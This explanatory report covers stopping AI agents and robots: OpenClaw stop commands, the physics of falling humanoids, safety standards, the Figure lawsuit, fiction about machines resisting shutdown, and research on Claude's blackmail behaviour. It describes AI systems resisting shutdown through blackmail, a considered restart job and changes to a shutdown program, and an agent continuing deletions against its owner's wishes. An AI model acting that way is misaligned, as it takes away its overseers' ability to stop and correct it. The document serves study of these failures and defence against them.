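The stop command should travel outside the model's conversation. A button on the owner's phone could send a fixed signal to ordinary software on the host, the computer where the agent runs, so stopping wouldn't depend on the model reading, retaining or following an instruction. During a risky job, pausing the task whenever the owner types a message would be safer. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes a similar setting, "interrupt", which ends the current run when a new message arrives. By default, however, OpenClaw passes the message to the model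 at the next break between steps. If "interrupt" had been available and switched on in Yue's case, her first question might have halted the deletions.

The software then has to end everything the agent started. In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the current run, clears queued messages and stops any helper agents. But programs running in the background need a separate command, and the documentation tells users to ask the agent to issue it. This is a poor arrangement if the owner is stopping the agent because it won't follow instructions. The host should keep its own list of these programs and end them itself.

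OpenClaw also has a stronger command, "openclaw gateway stop". It stops the Gateway, the program that runs the agents and connects them to chat apps. According to AllThings.How, people often confuse it with "/stop". An owner in a hurry shouldn't have to know the difference, so one button could try "/stop" first, then shut down the Gateway if the agent is still running after a second or two.

A stop also has to prevent a restart. OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service* explains that on Linux, stopping the Gateway doesn't prevent it from starting again at the next login or boot. On a Mac, the owner has to add an option to keep it off across reboots. Restarting the Gateway to deal with a runaway agent is riskier still, because some interrupted tasks resume afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes v2026.9.2* (2026). This is convenient after a crash, but after an emergency nothing should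 resume until the owner allows it, just as releasing a factory stop button doesn't start the machine.

Withdrawing the agent's permissions protects the owner if the host is out of reach or another copy of the agent is running elsewhere. The email service would refuse further deletions, and the home hub would refuse further commands. The hub must refuse them even if the agent still has a valid login. The owner should also be able to withdraw permissions without using the host, so that one frozen computer can't block both ways of stopping the agent.

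The hub then has to cancel commands the agent has already given, including a heating routine set for 2 a.m. and any command still waiting for a device that is offline. It should block new commands from the agent before turning the heater off, because otherwise a command already on its way could turn the heater on again a moment later. A moving robot is an exception, because its own controller should stop the motion at once, before anyone deals with logins and schedules.

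Each device should end in its own safe state, so the hub needs a short list of these states prepared in advance. For example, it should turn a freezer back on if the agent turned it off. The language model shouldn't draw up this list during the emergency, since it may have caused the problem. The owner also needs a separate way to stop one device without ending every task in the house.

After sending a stop command, the owner needs confirmation that it worked. When someone stops the Gateway through a chat, OpenClaw reports "Scheduled Gateway stop", which means it has accepted the request but may not have finished stopping. The Gateway gives running work some time to finish, then cancels the rest. This delay protects files from damage, but it could also let an agent that is deleting emails delete more. An emergency stop should cancel the work immediately and show the owner which parts have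 ended.

Where possible, a measurement should confirm that a physical device has stopped. A smart plug reading of no current is better evidence that a heater is off than a message from the heater's software. If the hub can't reach a device, it should tell the owner that the device's state is unknown and suggest unplugging it. Similarly, according to OpenClaw's documentation, one check on its host program reports an inconclusive result if it runs out of time.

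The stop also needs regular tests under worse conditions than the agent normally works in. During her weeks with a small inbox, Yue tested whether the agent followed her instructions, but not whether she could stop it once it no longer did. OpenClaw's developers had automated tests for stop phrases, and an early version of their fix included one confirming that "do not do that" would not stop the agent. They reversed that test before the release. Tests written by the people who chose the phrases are unlikely to reveal what a stranger would type.

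A maker could start with the tests in the table, using a lamp or a dummy inbox instead of anything dangerous.

| What to test | How to test it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | Press stop during a long task, with the phone locked | The task ends without a reply from the model |
| Host | Freeze the agent and leave a program running in the background | Both end, and neither restarts after a reboot |
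| Permissions | Let a second copy of the agent send a command after the stop | The service or hub refuses it |
| Device commands | Schedule the lamp to turn on in five minutes, then press stop | The lamp stays off |
| Confirmation | Disconnect the lamp from the network before pressing stop | The owner sees that its state is unknown |
| People | Ask a visitor to stop the task without help | The visitor finds the control within a few seconds |

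Makers should repeat these tests after every update that affects the agent, the host or the hub. Owners can do a shorter version, perhaps when they test their smoke alarms. For a restaurant with a dancing robot, the most useful test is the last one, and the newest employee should run it on a busy evening.

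## Robots that fall when the power is cut, 2025 and 2026

A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so it falls if someone cuts the power while it is standing. This means it can hurt someone even when its stop control works perfectly. Its designers have to work out how it should get down before its motors lose power.

### Why a legged robot needs power to stand

A humanoid robot usually keeps its knees slightly bent so that it can push off quickly. Its motors have to hold the knees in that position, as a person's thigh muscles do in a half squat, so the knees fold if the motors lose power. For example, if a 60-kilogram robot stands on both feet with each knee 10 centimetres in front of the weight that knee supports, each knee motor has to supply about 30 newton metres of torque, or twisting force, the whole time.

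A robot with rigid knees could still fall, because its feet are short and a small push can move its weight past its toes. Its computer has to keep measuring and correcting its lean. ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots include two-legged and four-legged robots and some that balance on wheels.

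Stopping is harder while the robot walks, because it is partly falling forward and catches itself with each step. To halt, it has to put a foot far enough ahead to absorb its forward motion. In a simple model that places all the weight at the centre of mass, this distance is the robot's speed multiplied by √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). A robot moving at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.8 metres up has to land its foot about 29 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. If the legs freeze with the foot closer than that, the robot topples forward even though every motor still has power.

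### How hard and how fast it falls

The energy released in a fall is mass × g × height. For a 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.8 metres, this is 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram box dropped from 4.8 metres. The real figure is perhaps 410 joules, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is about 10 centimetres above the floor. Falling down a flight of stairs 2.5 metres high would release about 1,470 joules more.

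After control stops, the robot's lean grows by a factor of roughly 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, which is about 0.29 seconds here. A robot standing still and only 1 centimetre off balance would be about 17 centimetres off after one second, too far for most feet to support it.

If a robot's joints stay stiff when the power is cut, it topples over in one piece. The head of a uniform body 1.6 metres tall would hit the floor at about 6.9 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour), and the robot could strike anyone within 1.6 metres of its feet. If the legs fold freely, the robot drops closer to straight down and could reach the floor in about 0.4 seconds, before a bystander who needs a second to notice the danger could move.

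The table applies the same formula to other bodies and postures. The heights are assumptions.

| Robot | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 60 kg | 0.8 m | 471 J |
| The same robot, kneeling | 60 kg | 0.5 m | 294 J |
| The same robot, sitting on the floor | 60 kg | 0.3 m | 177 J |
| Lighter humanoid, standing | 30 kg | 0.8 m | 235 J |
| Robot dog, standing | 15 kg | 0.3 m | 44 J |

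How badly a falling robot injures someone depends both on the energy of the fall and on which part of the robot lands on which part of the person. A 60-kilogram adult who faints releases about as much energy as the first robot in the table, but has a softer body. The energy figures are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how badly a particular fall would hurt someone.

### What each stop category does to the robot

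A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so a standing robot collapses, unable to catch itself or lower itself under control. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that this fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

Cutting the power immediately is sometimes still the right choice. A robot that is already on its back and kicking, as in Beijing, cannot fall. If a standing robot is pressing a person against a wall, continued force may do more harm than a fall would.

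In a category 1 stop, the robot can sit or kneel before it loses power. Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1, so this is allowed, but the legs stay powered for another two or three seconds. During that time the robot can kneel on a child's foot or trap a hand behind its knee. A timer should cut the power if the robot hasn't finished kneeling by then, even though it may fall.

A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing with its motors powered. That is fine for an ordinary pause, but a fault can still move or topple the robot. The robot also has to sit down before its battery runs out.

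A controller could stop the robot's arms immediately while the legs lower the body to a kneel, which would protect someone from a swinging arm without causing a fall. The designer would have to check that the robot can kneel with its arms frozen, since it may normally use them for balance. The controller could also choose how to stop based on the robot's posture, cutting power at once if a sensor showed the torso already near the floor and otherwise starting to kneel.

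### Ways to get down

Sitting or kneeling is the gentlest option on a clear, level floor. In the table's example, kneeling removes more than a third of the energy before the power goes off, and sitting on the floor removes more than 60%. A well-designed sitting posture also needs no power, because the body rests on a wide base. But a robot on a staircase may have no room to kneel, and one carrying a pan of soup could spill it.

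A robot can also go limp slowly when the power is cut. The motors commonly used in robot joints generate current when something turns them, and connecting their windings together makes that current resist the turning, so the joints fold gradually. This needs no battery power if the circuit makes the connection automatically when the supply fails. However, it does little for a robot that is already tipping over its toes.

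A robot can avoid the descent by staying braced, either with its motors holding the joints still or with mechanical brakes that lock them when the power fails, as on many factory arms. Brakes add weight and cost to every joint, and a locked robot is still likely to topple if someone bumps into it or if it was mid-step. It would then fall stiffly, with its head moving at close to its highest possible speed.

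A wide wheeled base avoids most of these problems. If the wheels are 25 centimetres from the centreline and the centre of mass is 0.6 metres up, the robot has to tilt about 23 degrees before it tips. Power can therefore be cut at once, provided that brakes keep the wheels from rolling down a slope. However, such a robot can't climb stairs. A robot that balances on two wheels falls much like a legged one when the power is cut.

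A lighter robot falls just as fast but does less damage. If the centre of mass of 1X's 30-kilogram NEO is halfway up its body, at 84 centimetres, a fall would release about 250 joules, a little over half as much as a fall by the 60-kilogram robot. A robot of NEO's weight could still kill a baby if it fell on one.

For a home on one floor, a wheeled base seems the best choice unless the robot has to step over things. A legged robot should be as light as its work allows and should kneel before the power goes off, with self-braking motors as a fallback.

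### When the battery, computer or sensor has failed

People often press an emergency stop because something has already gone wrong, so a stop that works only if every part of the robot works may fail when they need it. The table shows what each method requires after three kinds of failure.

| Method | Main battery fails | Main computer fails | Balance sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneel, then cut power | Needs a reserve battery | Needs a second controller that can run the movement | Needs another sensor, or the robot may tip on the way down |
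| Go limp slowly | Works if the motor circuit switches over automatically | Works if the circuit doesn't need the computer | Works, but the robot may tip |
| Stay braced with motors | Needs a reserve battery | Needs a second controller | Needs another sensor to keep its balance |
| Lock joints with brakes | Works if the brakes engage without power | Works if a separate circuit applies the brakes | Works only if the robot's weight is over its feet |
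| Wide wheeled base | Stays upright if the wheels brake | Stays upright if a separate circuit cuts power | Stays upright |
| Lighter body | Falls with less energy | Falls with less energy | Falls with less energy |

The reserve battery can be small because gravity supplies most of the energy needed to lower the robot. If the controller and motors need 500 watts for three seconds, they use 1,500 joules, or about 0.4 watt-hours, which is less than 3% of the energy in a typical phone battery. The reserve must deliver that power quickly, and the robot has to check it regularly, because a dead reserve battery could otherwise go unnoticed until the main battery fails.

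The second controller should store a simple kneeling movement and run it without the language model or the main computer. It also needs its own tilt sensor to avoid a common-cause failure. If both controllers shared a sensor, its failure could make the robot lose its balance and then ruin the attempt to kneel.

Unlike a heater, a walking robot carries its battery inside, so unplugging it only stops it from charging. The nearest equivalent to a plug is a switch that disconnects the battery from the motors, but someone has to reach it while the robot may be moving. If the switch disconnects everything at once, it also turns off the computer that keeps the robot balanced. A better design has a stop button that starts the kneeling movement and a separate battery disconnect for use once the robot is down.

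Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) lists battery fires among the hazards of a fall, along with hitting a bystander and dropping a load. A stop switch cannot make a damaged battery safe, so if the battery starts to burn, people have to leave the room and call the fire service.

### Using fewer emergency stops

Bivans proposes avoiding many falls by making full stops rarer. The robot would calculate a safety zone from its speed, floor friction and the height of its centre of gravity, and would slow down or take another route before a person got too close. In a workplace, a central controller could also slow robots down in crowded areas. According to Machine Design, Bivans belongs to the American expert group that advises ISO on robot safety. He also has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems through his company.

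Slowing down early is sensible, because a slow robot needs less room to stop and can place its feet more easily. But the method depends on software detecting people and judging the situation correctly, so it can't replace a simple stop for when the software gets either wrong. Bivans also suggests that a robot could send a warning to people's wearable devices milliseconds before it becomes unstable. Another robot could react in that time, but a person needs closer to a second.

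Homes make this harder because they have no central controller, and people and pets come close all the time. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, described a related problem at the 2025 Automate trade show. Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping when someone approaches, but a humanoid is useful because it touches things. A rule that stops it near any object would prevent it from working, so it has to distinguish a dish it should pick up from a person's hand.

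Wise also said that the industry lacked even an easy red button to stop a humanoid, and that there were no "cooperatively safe" humanoids, meaning robots that can share a space with people but don't handle the same object as them. Her admission carries some weight because her company, Agility, makes humanoids, although it also had an interest in promoting its work on safety. At the show, Agility's robot Digit moved containers inside a confined area.

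A mushroom-shaped stop button alone would not make a home robot safe to shut down. The maker should state in the manual whether pressing the button makes the robot kneel or fall, how far away to stand, whether the button works without Wi-Fi, and how to move the robot if it lands on someone. The maker should demonstrate these answers by stopping the robot mid-step and while it is carrying something, then repeating the tests with the main battery disconnected.

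### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, is the standard that deals most directly with falling. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when the committee's members review and comment on it. It still has to pass later votes, so its requirements can change. Robot Today expected publication in 2026 or 2027, and 2027 now looks more likely.

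*ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard posted by the British standards body BSI, describes the gap the standard should fill. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. According to Robot Today, the new draft treats falling as a separate hazard, and its working group deliberately avoided the word "humanoid". This seems wise, because robot dogs and machines that balance on two wheels can fall too.

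The draft won't apply to homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and lists consumer and household robots as examples of what it doesn't cover. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid steered entirely by a remote worker would therefore be outside the standard even in a factory, although its fall would be just as dangerous. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular workplaces, will follow.

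In the meantime, the North American technical report TR R15.108 gives makers a voluntary method for analysing the hazards of legged and wheeled balancing robots.

For household robots, ISO points to ISO 13482, a standard written before companies were selling humanoids for homes. Robot Today says the standard was not designed for walking on two legs or for decisions made by AI, so applying it to humanoids takes considerable interpretation. ISO's revision of the standard was moving into final approval by May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee.

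According to the interview's introduction, the revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee's own criticism is narrower. He says limits, test methods and enforcement are missing for hazards that arise from interaction, where the robot's behaviour changes what the person does, which then changes what the robot detects and does next.

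A fall can easily involve this kind of hazard. Suppose an elderly woman steadies herself on a robot's arm and a relative presses the stop button. The robot kneels as designed, and she loses her support and falls. The same stop would pass a test of the robot alone. Lee adds that the groups writing the standard don't systematically include the people most affected, especially older adults, whose movements may differ from what designers expect.

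IEEE Spectrum includes no reply from the committee. The committee could argue that only governments and courts can enforce standards, and that fixed limits would be premature for machines whose size, speed and uses are changing quickly. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't explain the lack of test methods. A laboratory could press the stop button while a robot was standing, walking or supporting someone's weight, and measure any impact with an instrumented dummy. Buyers could compare the results even without a pass mark.

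China has gone further in treating humanoids as a distinct product. In February 2026 its industry ministry released HEIS 2026, a national system of standards for humanoid robots and AI with a physical body, which covers household service among other uses. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it. Robot Today describes six parts, including one on complete machines, which covers whole-body stability, and one on safety and ethics, which requires robots to give people priority in public or shared spaces.

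The system also grades a robot's intelligence on five levels. A robot keeps its grade wherever it is used, whereas the North American approach is to assess each combination of robot, task and workplace. The North American approach works better for falls, because the same robot is more dangerous on a staircase or beside a cot than in an empty corridor. But few families could carry out such an assessment, so the maker would have to do it for typical homes. A high intelligence grade is also little help in predicting what happens when someone cuts the power, and Robot Today describes no specific rule for how a humanoid must stop.

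### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit alleges that the American robot maker Figure dropped work on an emergency stop while its staff were working close to powerful robots. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. Figure denies his allegations, which remain unproven.

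Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel says that when he joined in 2024, the company had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. In early 2025, chief executive Brett Adcock allegedly asked him what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a plan, but he says Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version.

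In July 2025, Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. According to the complaint, it moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Both comparisons come from his side of the case, and the news reports include no independent measurement. The threshold of pain also varies across the body, so the pain comparison is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold he used.

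According to the complaint, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee stood next to it. The punch narrowly missed the employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. If this account is accurate, no one was injured. An emergency stop would probably not have prevented the punch, because it would have been over before anyone could press a button. A limit on the robot's speed and force, or a barrier between it and the employee, would have been more useful.

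Gruendel then tried to get an emergency stop added to protect employees near the robots. According to Gizmodo, he claims the company cooperated at first but later more or less abandoned the effort. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), a blogger's summary of the complaint, says that Figure dropped certification of the emergency stop and that employees stood close to robots without reliable stop controls. Certification would have required checking how the control behaved when parts of it failed. For a humanoid, that check should also cover what happens to its balance.

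The complaint, quoted in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, also alleges that chief engineer Kyle Edelberg had a safety feature removed because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance". Gruendel claims that Edelberg weakened a safety plan the company had shown to investors.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a change in business direction, while a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had fired him for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. According to the complaint, Gruendel had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks earlier, which makes the claim of poor performance harder to accept without further evidence. However, Mike Kalil quotes a public post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", though the post was mainly about the battery and came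 before the July impact tests.

The case may never establish how dangerous the robot was. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Under one of the statutes Gruendel relies on, retaliation is presumed if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that Figure 02 can fracture a skull, and Figure could win by showing that it dismissed him for other reasons, even if the robot was dangerous. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported.

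## Stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and real failures

Fiction writers imagined machines that resist shutdown decades before researchers tested for this behavior. Their stories still influence how people interpret accidents, and they may also influence AI systems, because large language models (LLMs) learn from text that includes fiction.

Four questions help to compare the stories with real cases: whether the machine has information about the switch, what motive it has for carrying on, what means it has to do so, and whether there is a cut-off it can't reach.

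### Five fictional machines

Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) is about a robot caught between two of its rules, and nobody in it tries to switch the robot off. Three laws require Speedy, a robot on Mercury, to protect people first, obey orders second and protect itself third. Two engineers casually order it to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. There is a danger near the selenium pool, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. Speedy approaches until its self-protection balances the order, then circles the pool and talks nonsense as if drunk.

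The laws are worded as a ranking, but in the story they work as weights. Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. The two balance at 25 metres. Doubling the strength of the order would bring Speedy to 12.5 metres, which is still too far away to collect the selenium. Under a strict ranking, which an emergency stop needs, even a casual order would override any danger to the robot. One of the engineers finally breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which makes the first law outweigh the other two.

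In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story about a page long, an engineer closes a switch that joins the computers of all inhabited planets into one machine. Someone asks it whether there is a God, and it replies that there is one now. The engineer lunges for the switch, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Brown gives the machine no motive beyond its new power and mentions no other way to turn it off. Although the lightning is fantasy, a large current can weld a real switch shut.

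In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. HAL reports a fault that two astronauts can't find, so they go where it can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and three hibernating crew members. It then refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, because it considers the mission too important for him to endanger. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL turns on the crew because it was ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts, which conflicted with its basic task of giving accurate information. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he can operate by hand, and removes HAL's memory modules one at a time while HAL pleads with him, unable to stop him.

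In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles. To keep enemies from tampering with it, its builders seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply and deliberately leave no way to switch it off. Its purpose is to prevent war, and it concludes that this requires ruling over humanity. When people try to limit its power, it uses the missiles to force them to obey. Designers of real systems face a less extreme version of the builders' dilemma, because a stop control that anyone can use is also available to an attacker.

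*Demon Seed* (1977), based on a novel by Dean Koontz, has the setting most like a smart home. An AI named Proteus takes over the automated house of Susan Harris, whose husband helped create it. Proteus locks her in, kills a man who comes to help and forces her to bear a child through which it hopes to live on. The institute that runs Proteus can shut down its main computer, but Susan can't do this herself or call anyone who can.

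### Real cases and the same four questions

The table applies the questions to cases from 2025 and 2026. One of them, a robot that kicked at people in a shop in Saratov, Russia, needs a closer look.

| Case | Information about the switch | Likely motive or cause | Means | Cut-off out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Sleep beds | None | Lost connection to the cloud | Heating, motorised base | The plug |
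| OpenClaw in an email inbox | Unclear, since its stop software didn't recognise the messages | Continuing the task after losing an instruction | Email account | Power to the host computer |
| Haidilao's restaurant robot | No sign of any | Programmed dance | Moving arms and legs | Unknown |
| Robot at the Beijing conference | No sign of any | Reportedly a lost remote connection | Moving arms and legs | Unknown |
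| Robot in the Saratov shop | No sign of any | Disputed | Moving arms and legs | Reportedly a power button on its back |
| OpenAI's internal research assistant | Yes, from a workplace chat | Keeping a long job running | Considered an outside job that would restart it | Unknown |
| Palisade's maths test | Yes, from a warning message | Probably finishing the task | Could change the shutdown program | The computer running the test |
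| Anthropic's blackmail test | Yes, from emails | Continuing towards its assigned goal | Email and a secret | The systems used to replace it |

HAL, Colossus and Proteus all have information about shutdown, a motive to prevent it and the means to do so. In the table, this combination appears mainly in the two tests, where researchers arranged it. OpenAI's assistant came close in real use but dropped the idea of a restart job. The other cases can be explained without a motive.

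*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a version of the blackmail test in which a model writes that it has access to email but no other technical systems. It couldn't disable the shutdown directly, so its only target was the person in charge of it, whose affair it had read about.

An independent cut-off can keep the switch working, but it doesn't protect the person who has to use it. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL kills most of the crew before the survivor disconnects it. It therefore helps if several people can operate the switch, and if an assistant that can read private messages needs approval to send any.

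### What the stories foresee and what they miss

Asimov and Clarke foresaw that conflicting instructions could make a machine dangerous even if none of its parts were faulty. Google DeepMind gives a similar explanation for the shutdown tests, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time once the user had clearly given shutdown priority. HAL's case would be harder to fix because the astronauts didn't know about the secret order. The owner of a home assistant usually can't see the maker's standing instructions either, so they might not know why it kept running.

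The films also show how dangerous control of doors and power can be. Researchers have demonstrated that a calendar invitation can make an assistant open windows, and abusive former partners have reportedly changed door codes. A person was behind the commands in these cases, unlike in *Demon Seed*, where the machine acted on its own. An inside door handle that works without the computer offers much the same protection as Bowman's manual airlock.

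In *2001*, switching everything off could also be fatal. Before HAL turns on them, the astronauts discuss disconnecting its higher functions while leaving the ship's automatic systems running. A home needs the same separation, so that ending an agent's task doesn't turn off the freezer or the smoke alarm.

These five stories largely leave out outages. An Eight Sleep owner's overheated bed had lost contact with a server; it was not hostile. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is an older exception. Its characters live underground and depend on a vast machine for air and food, and many of them die when it breaks down.

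Fiction also tends to give the job of shutting down the machine to an expert. Bowman knows where HAL's memory is and how to remove it, and the scientist who designed Colossus leads the effort against it. At a Haidilao restaurant, by contrast, staff held on to a dancing robot while one of them apparently tried to stop it with a phone. Makers need to plan for someone who can't find the right menu in an app, even though such a scene would add little to a film.

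Stories about machines that refuse to be switched off are a poor guide to how often different failures happen. Writers choose a conflict between a person and a machine with a motive more often than a loose wire or a bad update because it makes a better plot. Someone who expected real failures to follow these plots might watch for threats and refusals and miss a heater that was still following an old command.

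### The robot in a Russian shop

On 31 August 2026, the electronics retailer Volga Store posted security-camera footage of its humanoid robot, Syoma, which it presents as a consultant. According to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*, a customer held out his hand to the robot and gave it a light push when it didn't respond. The robot then moved towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, and turned towards the employees who tried to contain it. Mint says no one reported any injuries.

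Nova's *Хуманоиден робот нападна клиент на магазин, след като го бутна* (2026) adds that the robot, apparently a Unitree G1, started playing music like a fight-scene soundtrack and took a wide combat stance. One of its high kicks seems to have hit an employee in the groin. About 20 seconds later, the robot stopped abruptly and raised its arms to form a T.

Many viewers attributed a motive to the robot. *Un robot umanoid era să ia la bătaie clienții unui magazin* describes jokes about the robot's "revenge". Ameesha S, in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, reports jokes about the film *The Terminator* and a robot rebellion, and says some viewers thought the robot was defending itself. News outlets encouraged this interpretation. Tom's Guide headlined its article *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* and added a question about whether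 this was the start of an uprising.

The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức offers a technical explanation. When someone pushes a humanoid, its controller may make it step, lean or swing its arms to bring its weight back over its feet. If a sensor gives a wrong reading after the push, the robot could keep moving or head towards someone nearby. The site concludes that there is too little evidence to call the incident an attack or retaliation.

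Balance recovery could explain the first few movements, but not the music or the combat stance, which fit a preset martial-arts routine better. Someone could have started the routine remotely or by accident, much as an employee at Haidilao apparently started the wrong dance. Infostart's *Bedurvult egy orosz humanoid robot, hárman tudták csak lefogni* (2026) notes that people can operate humanoids by remote control, so the kicks alone don't show that the robot chose to respond.

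The shop may also have staged the scene, a possibility the Russian technology site iXBT mentions in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (2026). Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* notes that Volga Store often uses Syoma in advertising, including a series of videos about the robot going on a date. In its statement, the shop joked that Syoma was having its "emotions" restarted and that the customer might have gained a new iPhone. The shop would probably have been less cheerful if it believed its robot had nearly injured someone, but this doesn't prove the scene was staged.

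Accounts of how the incident ended also differ. Mint says a worker grabbed the robot from behind, and Infostart says three people had to hold it so that someone could switch it off. According to Charter97's *Видеохит: в России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026), an employee went behind it and pressed the power button on its back. If so, someone could switch the robot off by hand, but only from within reach of its arms and legs.

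What to do next depends on the explanation. If the robot was angry, the advice would be to treat robots politely. If someone triggered a kicking routine by mistake, the shop should disable that routine around customers and give staff a stop control they can use from a distance. If the balance controller responded wrongly to the push, the maker should test how it handles pushes. Every measure except politeness would also protect a customer who bumped into the robot by accident.

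A less ambiguous case came from a martial-arts show in Urumqi, China, a few weeks earlier. TSN's *В Росії робот влаштував бійку з покупцем* (2026) reports that a humanoid performing a spinning kick accidentally struck a boy in the stomach. No one had pushed the robot, so there was nothing to suggest revenge. The boy doubled over in pain and fell back into the crowd, while the robot wobbled, regained its balance and continued its routine.

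It is hard to say how much of the reaction to the Saratov video came from films. People readily see motives in movement. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all described the shapes as living characters. Films may therefore have inspired the Terminator jokes without creating the habit of seeing motives in movement. Either way, "it fought back" is an interpretation of what the video shows.

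### Did Claude learn blackmail from fiction?

An LLM learns to predict a huge amount of text in pretraining, and developers then teach it to behave as an assistant in post-training. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems fighting for survival might reproduce that behaviour in a situation that resembles one of those accounts.

In 2026, Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail attempts on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Press reports, including Leistner's (2026) *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, emphasize fiction. But internet text also includes news, forum arguments and safety research, so Anthropic's statement isn't limited to novels and films.

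Kutasov and colleagues give a more cautious technical account. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail, after considering whether post-training had accidentally rewarded it. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model faced a dilemma as an agent with access to email, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

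In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This suggests that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI. The model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

The team also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They showed the AI's reasons as well as its actions, but the researchers aren't sure whether this was necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

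This is good evidence that stories can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that other stories caused the blackmail. A treatment can work without reversing the original cause. For example, extra driving lessons can reduce accidents caused by icy roads.

Other results support the explanation based on gaps in training. When the team trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked equally well without needing to change the model's view of fictional machines.

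According to Slashdot, Anthropic says its models haven't blackmailed anyone in tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas earlier ones did so in up to 96% of trials. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, so a model can score near zero on the blackmail test and still misbehave elsewhere.

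### Training with and without text about AI

A stronger test is to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. They trained one on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed from that text documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, including ones about HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The invented documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction.

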